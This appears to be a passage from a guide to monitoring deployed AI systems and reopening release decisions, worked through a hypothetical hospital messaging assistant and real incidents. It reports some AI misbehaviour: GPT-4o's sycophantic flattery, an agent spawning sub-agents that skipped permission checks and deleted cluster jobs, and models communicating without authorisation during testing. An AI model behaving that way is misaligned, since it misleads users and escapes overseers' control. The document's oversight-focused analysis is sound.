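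Narrower searches waste less of reviewers' time. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, reviewers confirmed an error in 48% of the records flagged by a search about dizziness and 30% of those flagged by a search about abdominal pain. But a search for a few symptoms would miss patients with other emergencies, so the hospital would have to lower its estimate of the check's coverage.

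### Choosing the trigger

In the release test, the assistant missed emergencies at a rate equivalent to 2.7 a month. The check finds half of all misses, so at that rate it would find an average of 1.3 a month. It would find an average of five a month at the threshold of ten misses, and ten a month at twice the threshold, or 20 misses.

The count in any one month also depends on chance. If misses happen independently, it follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of exactly *k* detections is

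> e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

where λ is the average number. For an average of 1.33, the chance of no detections is 26%. The chances of one, two, three and four are 35%, 23%, 10% and 3.5%. That leaves 1.2% for five or more.

| True miss rate | Misses a month | Average detections | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13%, as in the release test | 2.7 | 1.3 | 15% | 1.2% |
| 0.5%, the threshold | 10 | 5 | 88% | 56% |
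| 1%, twice the threshold | 20 | 10 | 99.7% | 97% |

The network therefore sets two triggers. After three detections in a month, the clinical lead must investigate. If the assistant is as good as it was in the test, this will happen by chance about twice a year, which is tolerable because an investigation takes a few days' work. After five detections, the executive must reopen the release decision. This could take a useful service away from patients, so false alarms should be rare. They would occur in 1.2% of months, or about once in seven years. Staff act as soon as the fifth detection arrives, without waiting for the end of the month.

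All of this assumes that the check reveals half of the misses. If it reveals only a quarter, an assistant at the threshold would average 2.5 detections a month, and the trigger of five would go off in 11% of months instead of 56%. The network can test the assumption against misses it learns about in other ways. If relatives' complaints revealed eight misses in a year and the check had already found four of them, the assumption of half would be plausible. But relatives are most likely to complain about the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to reach an emergency department, so this comparison probably overstates the share of misses the check reveals.

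For the same reason, the check makes the misses look more serious than they are. Suppose 1 miss in 20 causes serious harm and all the seriously harmed patients reach one of the network's emergency departments. The check finds only half of all misses, so 1 in 10 of those it finds would involve serious harm. The board promised to reconsider its limit if more than 1 in 20 misses caused serious harm, so it could reopen the question needlessly if it didn't correct for this.

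### False alarms and delay

An assistant at the threshold would not set off the trigger of five in 44% of months. Lowering the trigger to four would reduce this to 27%, but would raise false alarms from 1.2% of months to 4.6%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises choosing tests by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of noticing late. For the hospital, more patients are missed when detection is late, while a false alarm slows replies and gives nurses extra work.

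Collecting data for longer lowers both error rates. Over three months, the check would find 4 misses on average at the release-test rate and 15 at the threshold. A trigger of nine misses would go off in 2% of three-month periods if the assistant were at the release-test rate, and in 96% if it were at the threshold. But an assistant at twice the threshold could miss 60 patients before anyone added up the total. The network can use the monthly trigger to catch large failures and the three-month total to catch smaller ones.

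*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that hospitals have long used control charts for this purpose. A control chart plots a measurement over time with limits around its normal range. Staff investigate when the measurement leaves that range, because the cause is then probably a real change rather than ordinary variation. A cumulative sum chart adds up deviations across periods, so several slightly bad months can together trigger an alarm.

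Better statistics can also shorten the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human judgements with many from another AI model. In one experiment, the researchers began giving a question-answering model prompts it couldn't answer correctly. The method raised the alarm sooner on average and kept false alarms below its 15% target. The hospital would be looking for a much smaller change, from about 1 error in 750 emergencies to 1 in 200, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement.

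### Leading and lagging signals

The emergency department check is a *lagging* signal because it counts harms that have already happened. A *leading* signal shows that harm is becoming more likely. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives a driverless car's collisions as an example of a lagging signal and a single sensor's failures to detect pedestrians as an example of a leading one. Other sensors may still detect the pedestrian, so engineers can learn from the failure before anyone is hurt.

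At the hospital, a near miss is an emergency that the language model misses but the symptom screen catches. At the rate seen in the release test, about 13 would occur each month. The nurse who reads the flagged message can record each one the same day.

If the model deteriorated until both near misses and actual misses doubled, the assistant would miss 5.3 patients a month, which is still within the limit. The emergency department trigger of five would go off in only 13% of those months. A trigger of 22 near misses would go off in about 84% of them, and would give false alarms in fewer than 2% of months at the original rate. The network could then start repairs before the assistant crossed its limit. Other high-risk industries record near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

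The network should also test the screen directly, for example by sending it 100 made-up emergencies every hour. A working screen would catch about 95 of them, and a broken one would catch none. Sending the same messages through the whole assistant would be a worse test, because the model alone misses only 0.8% of emergencies. Even if the screen had failed completely, the assistant would have a 45% chance of handling all 100 correctly. The release test had to cover the whole system, but after release, staff need to know which safeguard has stopped working.

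### Reports and misleading outcomes

People notice failures that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than monitors. A patient may never learn that the assistant should have sent her to hospital, but an emergency doctor might see the conversation on the patient's phone. The network should give its doctors a short form for reporting such cases, and a single credible report should trigger a clinician's review of the conversation within a day.

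A lack of complaints proves much less. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. People also can't use a complaint channel they don't know about.

Medical outcomes can mislead too, particularly about unnecessary referrals. Some patients whom the assistant sent to urgent care may have avoided serious illness because they arrived early, so counting everyone who turned out not to be seriously ill could overstate the number of unnecessary referrals. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how a model looks wrong when it prompts successful treatment, and how this bias grows as the model gets better at helping patients. Researchers could avoid the bias by withholding the model's advice from randomly chosen patients, but a hospital could hardly do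 that with people who might be having a heart attack. Instead, clinicians can judge a sample of referrals from the messages alone, without knowing what happened next.

### Drift

*Drift* is a change in the data or in what the right answer is. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Their paper covers predictive models and excludes language models, but the distinction also applies to the hospital.

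In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, patients might start dictating their messages and ramble more. The network can detect this within days by comparing new messages with the test set, before it knows how any patient fared. Feng and colleagues describe a real case in which a model that predicted hospital admissions became less accurate after COVID-19 changed some of its inputs, including how patients arrived at the emergency department and how fast they were breathing.

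In *label shift*, some outcomes become more common. If a heatwave doubled emergencies to 4,000 a month, the assistant would miss twice as many patients even if it worked as well as before, and the chance of three or more detections would rise from 15% to 50%. The clinical lead therefore needs the number of emergencies as well as the number of misses, or she could mistake the effect of the heatwave for a fault in the software.

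*Concept drift* is harder to detect, because the right answer changes while the messages look the same. New medical guidance might turn a symptom that used to justify a routine appointment into an emergency. Comparing messages would not reveal this change, so someone has to track the guidance and update the test set. Suppliers can cause a similar problem by changing the model. CDDO forbids silent updates and expects a service to pause by default until staff have revalidated it.

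### When the data stop

The emergency department check will find no misses in 26% of months even when everything is working. It will also find none if the emergency departments stop sending their records, so a monitoring failure can be mistaken for a good result.

A *silence trigger* requires someone to act when expected data fail to arrive. The emergency departments send the network a file every morning, and the team adds a fictional patient whom the check should flag. If the file is missing or the fictional patient doesn't appear on the list, the analyst in charge must find out why by the end of the day. After three days without a working check, the network treats the signal as failed, and nurses review the assistant's drafts until the signal returns.

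This rule will sometimes restrict a good assistant because of a computer fault. The three-day grace period keeps that rare. In that time, an assistant at the threshold would miss about one patient. Without the rule, a team with broken monitoring would get fewer alarms than one with working monitoring, and would have little reason to fix it quickly.

Signals that normally record many events need a lower trigger as well as an upper one. If near misses fell from 13 a month to five or fewer, the model might have improved, or the screen might have stopped catching its mistakes. A count that low would occur by chance in less than 1% of months. Monitors can also fail because of outdated information, wrong thresholds or too many alerts, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying in advance what happens when they do.

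### The hospital's plan

The main entries fit in one table. In the memo itself, people's names would stand next to the job titles.

| Assumption | Source and coverage | Delay | Trigger | Person and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses at most 0.5% of emergencies | Emergency department records; about half of misses | Up to a week | 3 detections in a month | Clinical lead investigates |
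| The same | The same | The same | 5 detections in a month | Executive reopens the decision |
| The symptom screen works | 100 test messages an hour; only the kinds of emergency in the test | An hour | Fewer than 85 caught | Screen's owner has nurses check drafts |
| The model is as good as it was in testing | Near misses that nurses confirm; none that the screen also missed | A day | 22 or more in a month, or 5 or fewer | Manager of the supplier contract has the team rerun the 1,500 test messages |
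| Patients write much like the test messages | All typed messages | A week | Difference larger than in any week of the trial | Head of testing collects new test messages |
| The emergency department check works | Daily file and fictional patient | A day | Either one missing | Analyst finds the cause; after three days, nurses check drafts |

Adding more signals would reveal more kinds of failure but also cause more false alarms. If ten independent signals each had a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there would be at least one false alarm in about 18% of months. Staff who investigate many false alarms may start to dismiss real alarms. The network should therefore leave out a measurement, such as average reply length, unless it can name an assumption the measurement tests and a person who would act on the result.

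## How monitoring signals reopen the decision

Suppose the emergency department check finds one, two and one missed emergencies in the hospital assistant's first three months. In the fourth month the check finds five, the last on the 30th, so the executive has to reopen her decision. She and her staff have to contain the harm, find out which assumption in the memo failed, re-estimate the residual risk, make a new decision, and correct the old record.

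They contain the harm before they know the cause, because five detections do not yet prove a fault. The alarm goes off in 56% of months if the assistant has worsened to the 0.5% limit, and in 1.2% if it is still as good as in the release test, so it is about 47 times as likely after such a decline. If the executive had put the chance of that decline at 5% in any given month, she should now put it at 71%. If she had put it at 1%, she should now put it at only 32%. Either probability is high enough to justify restricting the assistant that evening, but not telling the board that it has failed.

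### The hospital reopens its memo

Nurses start checking every draft the same evening. Five misses are known, but the check that found them catches only about half, so perhaps five more patients went to other hospitals or are still at home. Clinicians read recent conversations that resemble the known misses and phone anyone who may still need care.

Before anyone repairs anything, an engineer saves the logs and the exact version of the software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second Risk Report, describes an investigation that lacked such records. An AI agent working for an Anthropic employee started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the company's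 monitoring did not cover those agents.

The hospital's team then looks for the failed assumption. The symptom screen still catches its test messages, and the number of emergencies is normal. But four of the five missed patients had dictated their messages, using a button the network added to its phone app at the start of the month. The memo listed typed messages as the only surface the team had tested. The weekly comparison with the test set also covered only typed messages, so it gave no warning.

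The new risk estimate depends on which months the team counts. Nine detections in four months suggest 4.5 misses a month, with an upper bound of 7.9, which is within the limit of ten. The fourth month alone suggests ten misses, with an upper bound of 21. The estimate from the fourth month alone is the better one, because the first three months came before the dictation button changed the system. Anyone who wants to keep the assistant running will prefer the four-month estimate, but that would be the better one if nothing had changed and the fourth month was only bad luck.

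A direct test is better than either calculation. Volunteers dictate 1,000 test emergencies, and the assistant misses 20, or 2%. Patients now dictate 400 of the 2,000 emergencies a month, so the assistant would miss about eight of those and two of the typed ones. The total of about ten is slightly more than the limit allows.

The executive has the same options as at launch, and the team still has to show at 95% confidence that the assistant meets the limit. She decides to let the assistant answer typed messages while nurses answer dictated ones. The nurses will miss about four of the 400 dictated emergencies, so total misses fall from ten a month to six. Sending every message back to the nurses would raise the total to 20.

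Finally, the team adds a dated note under the old entry to correct the record. In the note, the team explains that the estimate of 2.7 misses a month stopped being valid when the button appeared, and that the assistant probably missed about ten patients that month. The team leaves the old figure in place so that later readers can tell the executive was relying on a wrong estimate. The team sends the note to everyone who received the original memo.

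### What to agree before the release

The memo should state the conditions for reopening the decision before launch, when nobody knows which later arguments those conditions will weaken. People will argue differently once the assistant is running. By then, managers have moved nurses to other work, patients have got used to quick replies, and the executive would have to admit she may have been wrong.

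The memo also needs a *default action*, which applies until someone makes a new decision. At the hospital, nurses check drafts from the fifth detection until the executive signs again. Without this rule, the assistant would keep running unrestricted while she was on leave, even though nobody had accepted the extra risk.

Having nurses check drafts is safer than switching the assistant off, but only if the network keeps enough nurses available. If checking a draft takes a minute, 200,000 conversations a month require about 110 hours of nursing a day, or 14 eight-hour shifts. The executive should see this staffing requirement before she signs, because the default won't work if nobody can staff it.

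An expiry date deals with failures that no trigger covers. The hospital's memo might expire after a year, with the default action taking effect unless the executive signs a new one. Renewals can become a formality, so each should require new evidence, such as results on a test set made from that year's messages.

Some conditions for reopening a decision should be events. For example, the hospital should have reopened its decision before any patient used the new way of sending messages. A similar failure elsewhere is another good condition. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the first of the hacking incidents involving its models had gone unnoticed for about three months, until a comparable failure at OpenAI prompted a search.

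The memo should also specify who may dismiss a signal. In July 2026, the Hugging Face breach, a failure during OpenAI's testing, led OpenAI to slow its work and strengthen its monitoring. An internal team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but according to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had escalated it as significant. At the hospital, the clinical lead may investigate three detections by herself, but she should send her conclusion to someone outside the assistant's team even if she thinks they happened by chance.

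### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

Before launch, the model did well on most automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no release test for it. It gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

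OpenAI assumed that users' approval meant the model was good for them, and it trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model trained partly on approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B result was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they were more independent of users' approval.

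Several of OpenAI's changes, including the new ratings signal and changes to the model's memory of past conversations, had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. A memo based only on separate tests of each change would have missed this.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use, internal signals and users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. To reduce the harm, staff changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

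OpenAI contained the problem about three days after the first users got the update, before it had fully worked out the cause. It could do this because it still had a working older version. It also had an advantage the hospital lacks, because ChatGPT's users could see the flattery and complain, while a patient falsely reassured about her chest pain has no reason to complain.

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". After investigating further, OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May that described the testers' warnings and the decision to overrule them. The later account is more useful to anyone writing release rules because it identifies a mistake in the decision as well as one in the training.

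OpenAI then changed the decision rule. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgement, and even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.

This was the right lesson, but the new rule doesn't specify how much unease is enough. Testers will find something slightly odd in almost any model, so a company in a hurry could still dismiss a concern as too vague. A hospital could make the rule firmer by letting any two clinicians who have tested the assistant stop a launch until the executive answers them in writing.

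### Eleven months without Anthropic's filters

Anthropic uses filters, which it calls classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the filters and generated about 133 million exchanges.

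The assumption about coverage failed because Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a place where misuse could happen. Most contractors on these platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and Anthropic had left their vetting to the firms that supplied them. Many of those firms had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic now thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

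A setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging of messages they would have flagged, so those messages never reached a reviewer. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is identifies the signal that led Anthropic to the gap. In the same month, an outside tip alerted the company that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

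A silence trigger could have revealed the filter problem much sooner. The platforms carried about 12 million exchanges a month, including some where contractors tried to get dangerous answers. A working filter would almost certainly have flagged some of those attempts, so a month without any flags should have prompted someone to check the filter. Anthropic could also have sent a known test message through every platform each day and raised an alarm if the filter let it through.

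Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent on the platforms in the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises meant to test the model's limits, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

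This is fairly reassuring. Anthropic also makes the good point that most of the conversations were short, and it believes someone would need sustained help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. But a malicious contractor with a testing job could have asked dangerous questions as part of the work, and staff only sampled those transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378, the sample would have had a 5% chance of containing no concerning transcripts even if 34 of the 378 were concerning. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job compared with checking 133 million exchanges.

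Besides re-estimating the harm from this gap, Anthropic concluded that finding it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and raised its February rating for the risk from "very low" to "low". This reasoning is sound, because a company that misses one gap for eleven months should be less confident that there are no others.

The correction was slow, however. Anthropic closed the gap in April but did not publish the new rating until 14 August. The review took time, but a hospital in this position should attach a note to the old memo on the first day saying that it is checking the rating. An outside reviewer could also help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one, and Mowshowitz would want it to do so next time at the latest.

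### Waymo's cars and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's driverless cars usually stopped, but in autumn 2025 some set off again too early. Waymo explained the cause to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

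The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo had assumed that the feature would keep working safely after a change to another part of the system.

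Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the wide deployment. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo recognised this as the start of a pattern only later, when engineers studied the rising number of such events in October. Its Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the whole fleet had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event.

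Outsiders were following the problem too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had passed close to children getting off a bus. By November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

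Waymo's filing does not describe any limit on driving near schools before the cars received the fix. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. A temporary limit would have meant fewer rides, but it would have reduced the danger before engineers finished the software. In January, Education Week (2026) reported that Austin was again asking for one.

On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed evidence including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer saying that it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it can't show that Waymo has fixed a particular fault.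 Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

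This incident had a different cause from the one in the recall, since the car drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could therefore have fixed the software fault completely and still had cars passing school buses. NHTSA had allowed for this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which defined the problem as any passing of a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. The hospital should likewise keep its decision open until *missed emergencies* are back within the limit, even if engineers have already fixed the fault they found.

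On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over the longer period.

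To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses, which it had asked Waymo in December. Waymo's reply to the new inquiry also lacks this figure. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But school buses run much less in summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation.

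A reopened decision needs a test for closing it. Suppose the hospital repairs the assistant and lets it answer dictated messages. The network could keep the decision open for three months and close it only if the emergency department check finds eight misses or fewer. An assistant that was again as good as in the release test would pass about 98% of the time, and one still at the limit would pass about 4%. During those months, nurses should check the draft replies to dictated messages to protect patients in case the repair hasn't worked, and the team should count the mistakes the nurses correct as misses.

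NHTSA also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. A hospital should likewise record how it first learned of each miss, so the team can test its assumption that the emergency department check finds half of them.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Developers of the most capable models also have to report some incidents to governments. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 has set a 15-day deadline since January 2026. Deadlines in the EU's code of practice depend on the harm.

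| Rules | In force | First report due | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | The AI Act's duties since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; the code itself is voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | learns that its model was involved |

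A developer will rarely know the cause of an incident within two or three days. The EU's code allows for this with a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A memo should name the person who files the first report, because the people investigating the failure will be busy and may want to wait until they are certain.

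These deadlines don't cover everything that should reopen a release decision. SB 53 mostly concerns incidents that have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's missing filters would probably not qualify, because they led to no known misuse. The hospital's missed emergencies wouldn't qualify either, because the hospital doesn't develop frontier models, though health regulators may have their own rules. The memo therefore needs an internal deadline for reporting failed safeguards, even when nobody has found any harm. The hospital could require the owner of a safeguard to report a failure to the executive within a day.

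All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of a problem, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still be months late. The hospital should record when each failure began and when staff discovered it, and report the time between the two to the board.

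## A complete example memo and the objections to such memos

The hospital's memo fits on little more than a page. The names in it are invented, like the figures.

> **Release decision memo: patient message assistant, version 1.4**
>
> *Decision requested.* May version 1.4 answer patients' typed messages at all hours, in the languages the team has tested?
>
> *Recommendation.* Version 1.4 should be allowed to do this if the symptom screen checks every message and enough nurses stay on call to check the assistant's drafts when a trigger requires it.
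>
> *Benefit and alternatives.* Patients get an answer in minutes. If nurses keep answering alone, they will miss about 20 emergencies a month. Nurses could check every draft, but this takes 14 shifts a day and nobody has measured how many emergencies they would miss. A delay would allow a harder test, but nurses would keep missing emergencies in the meantime.
>
> *Main danger.* A patient may mention an emergency symptom in passing and stay at home because the assistant answers only the rest of her message. Appendix B lists six other risks, which two clinicians outside the team judged minor.
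>
> *Limit.* The assistant may miss at most 0.5% of emergency conversations, or ten a month. The board set this at half the nurses' rate of 1%, to leave a margin for error.
>
> *Remaining risk.* The best estimate is that the assistant will miss 0.13% of emergency conversations, which means 2.7 misses a month and 1.6 patients seriously harmed a year. The upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.42%, or 8.4 misses a month and about 5 patients seriously harmed a year. The assistant missed 2 of 1,500 test emergencies. Clinicians wrote these, so real messages may be harder. The team has not tested dictated messages or long conversations.
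>
> *Safeguard and owner.* Without the symptom screen, the assistant would miss 16 emergencies a month. Joan Pettit, head of clinical safety, owns the screen and may restrict the assistant without asking anyone.
>
> *Triggers.*
> - If three missed emergencies are found in a month, Peter Lund, clinical lead, investigates.
> - If five are found in a month, nurses check every draft until Dr Doyle decides again.
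> - If the screen catches fewer than 85 of its 100 hourly test messages, Ms Pettit has nurses check every draft.
> - If no emergency department data arrives for three days, Ms Pettit does the same.
> - If the team adds a new model or a new way to send messages, Dr Doyle decides again before patients use it.
>
> *Objection.* Dr Tom Birch, emergency physician, advises against night-time use until two nurses cover the flagged messages. Dr Doyle replies that the assistant now sends a patient to urgent care if no nurse opens her flagged message within ten minutes. Dr Birch answers that nobody has tested this with a full queue, and still advises delay. The board has seen this exchange.
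>
> *Expiry.* This approval ends after 90 days. Nurses then check every draft unless Dr Doyle signs a new memo.
>
> *Acceptance.* I accept the remaining risk on the network's behalf.
>
> Dr Karen Doyle, chief medical officer, 2 March

The request and the recommendation come first so that Dr Doyle knows what she is judging as she reads the rest. The limit comes before the estimate because a reader who sees a small estimate first may decide it is acceptable before learning what the board allows. Dr Birch's objection is near the end so that Dr Doyle has just read it when she signs.

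Ninety days is long enough to tell a good assistant from a bad one using the emergency department check. The board could allow renewal only if the check has found eight or fewer missed emergencies, which is also the test for closing a reopened decision. The new approval could then last a year.

### Filling in the form instead of thinking

A team could complete every line of this memo and learn nothing about its assistant. Something similar happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a team at the Ministry of Defence. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

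The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's finding, quoted in the London Review of Books. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they had little reason to search hard for a fault that could destroy it. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and listed faults including obscure language, too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and audits that covered only the process.

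The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan make the point more generally by distinguishing "safety work", the forms, meetings and audits done in the name of safety, from the safety of the work itself. An organisation can keep adding forms without making anyone's job safer.

The Nimrod inquiry gives little support for abolishing such documents, however. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints a passage in which Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. This is one investigator's judgement in hindsight, and it cannot be tested. Still, he wanted to keep safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases". That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

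I like the new name, "risk case", because someone writing one has to start by looking for danger, though a name can't do much by itself.

The hospital's equivalent of "safe anyway" would be thinking that millions of people already use the supplier's model. Lord Cullen, who led a British rail crash inquiry, said safety cases were meant to help people think about risk, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

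A short memo avoids some of the Nimrod's problems because Dr Doyle can read all of it. But it is also easier to fill in without thinking, and a language model can now write a convincing one in seconds.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, discusses the same problem among intelligence analysts. If managers judge analysts only on how they reach their conclusions, the analysts may focus on looking rigorous, and the procedure can become a ritual. Judging people on results can also cause problems. At H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole.

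The hospital can combine the two approaches. Its second memo should open by comparing the first memo's prediction, about four detections in 90 days, with the number the check found. A team that expects this comparison has a reason to estimate honestly. Frontier developers can't do the same for catastrophes, because a year without one looks the same whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The memo also needs a line on what the team changed because it had to write the memo. In this example, the line would list the automatic referral after ten minutes, which the team added in response to Dr Birch. If the line is empty, Dr Doyle should ask what writing the memo achieved.

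A team could invent a trivial change to fill the line, so the network should also test its reviewers. Before the review, someone outside the team could alter one figure in the draft, for example by raising the number of missed test messages from two to five, which would fail the release test. If the reviewers raise no objection, they haven't checked the result against the limit, and someone else should review the corrected memo.

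### When the launch is already settled

Even a careful memo makes no difference if the launch will go ahead regardless. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against it. They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

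Engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected. The hospital's memo addresses both failures. The team has to show at 95% confidence that the assistant meets the limit, and Dr Birch's final statement goes to Dr Doyle and the board. Neither rule helps if Dr Doyle has privately made up her mind.

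Critics make similar complaints about AI companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made the work faster. Jan Leike, who co-led one of the company's safety teams, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web.

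David Robinson's criticism is especially relevant because he wrote documents of this kind, leading the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that the problem is its culture rather than a missing rule. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he also described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good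 choices.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It slowed its work on Astra in August, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that it had delayed a model release over safety concerns, so at least some launch dates were open to change. But a delay of a few weeks doesn't show that OpenAI would have accepted a refusal to approve a release, and a few exceptions can't settle Robinson's complaint about the usual pace of work.

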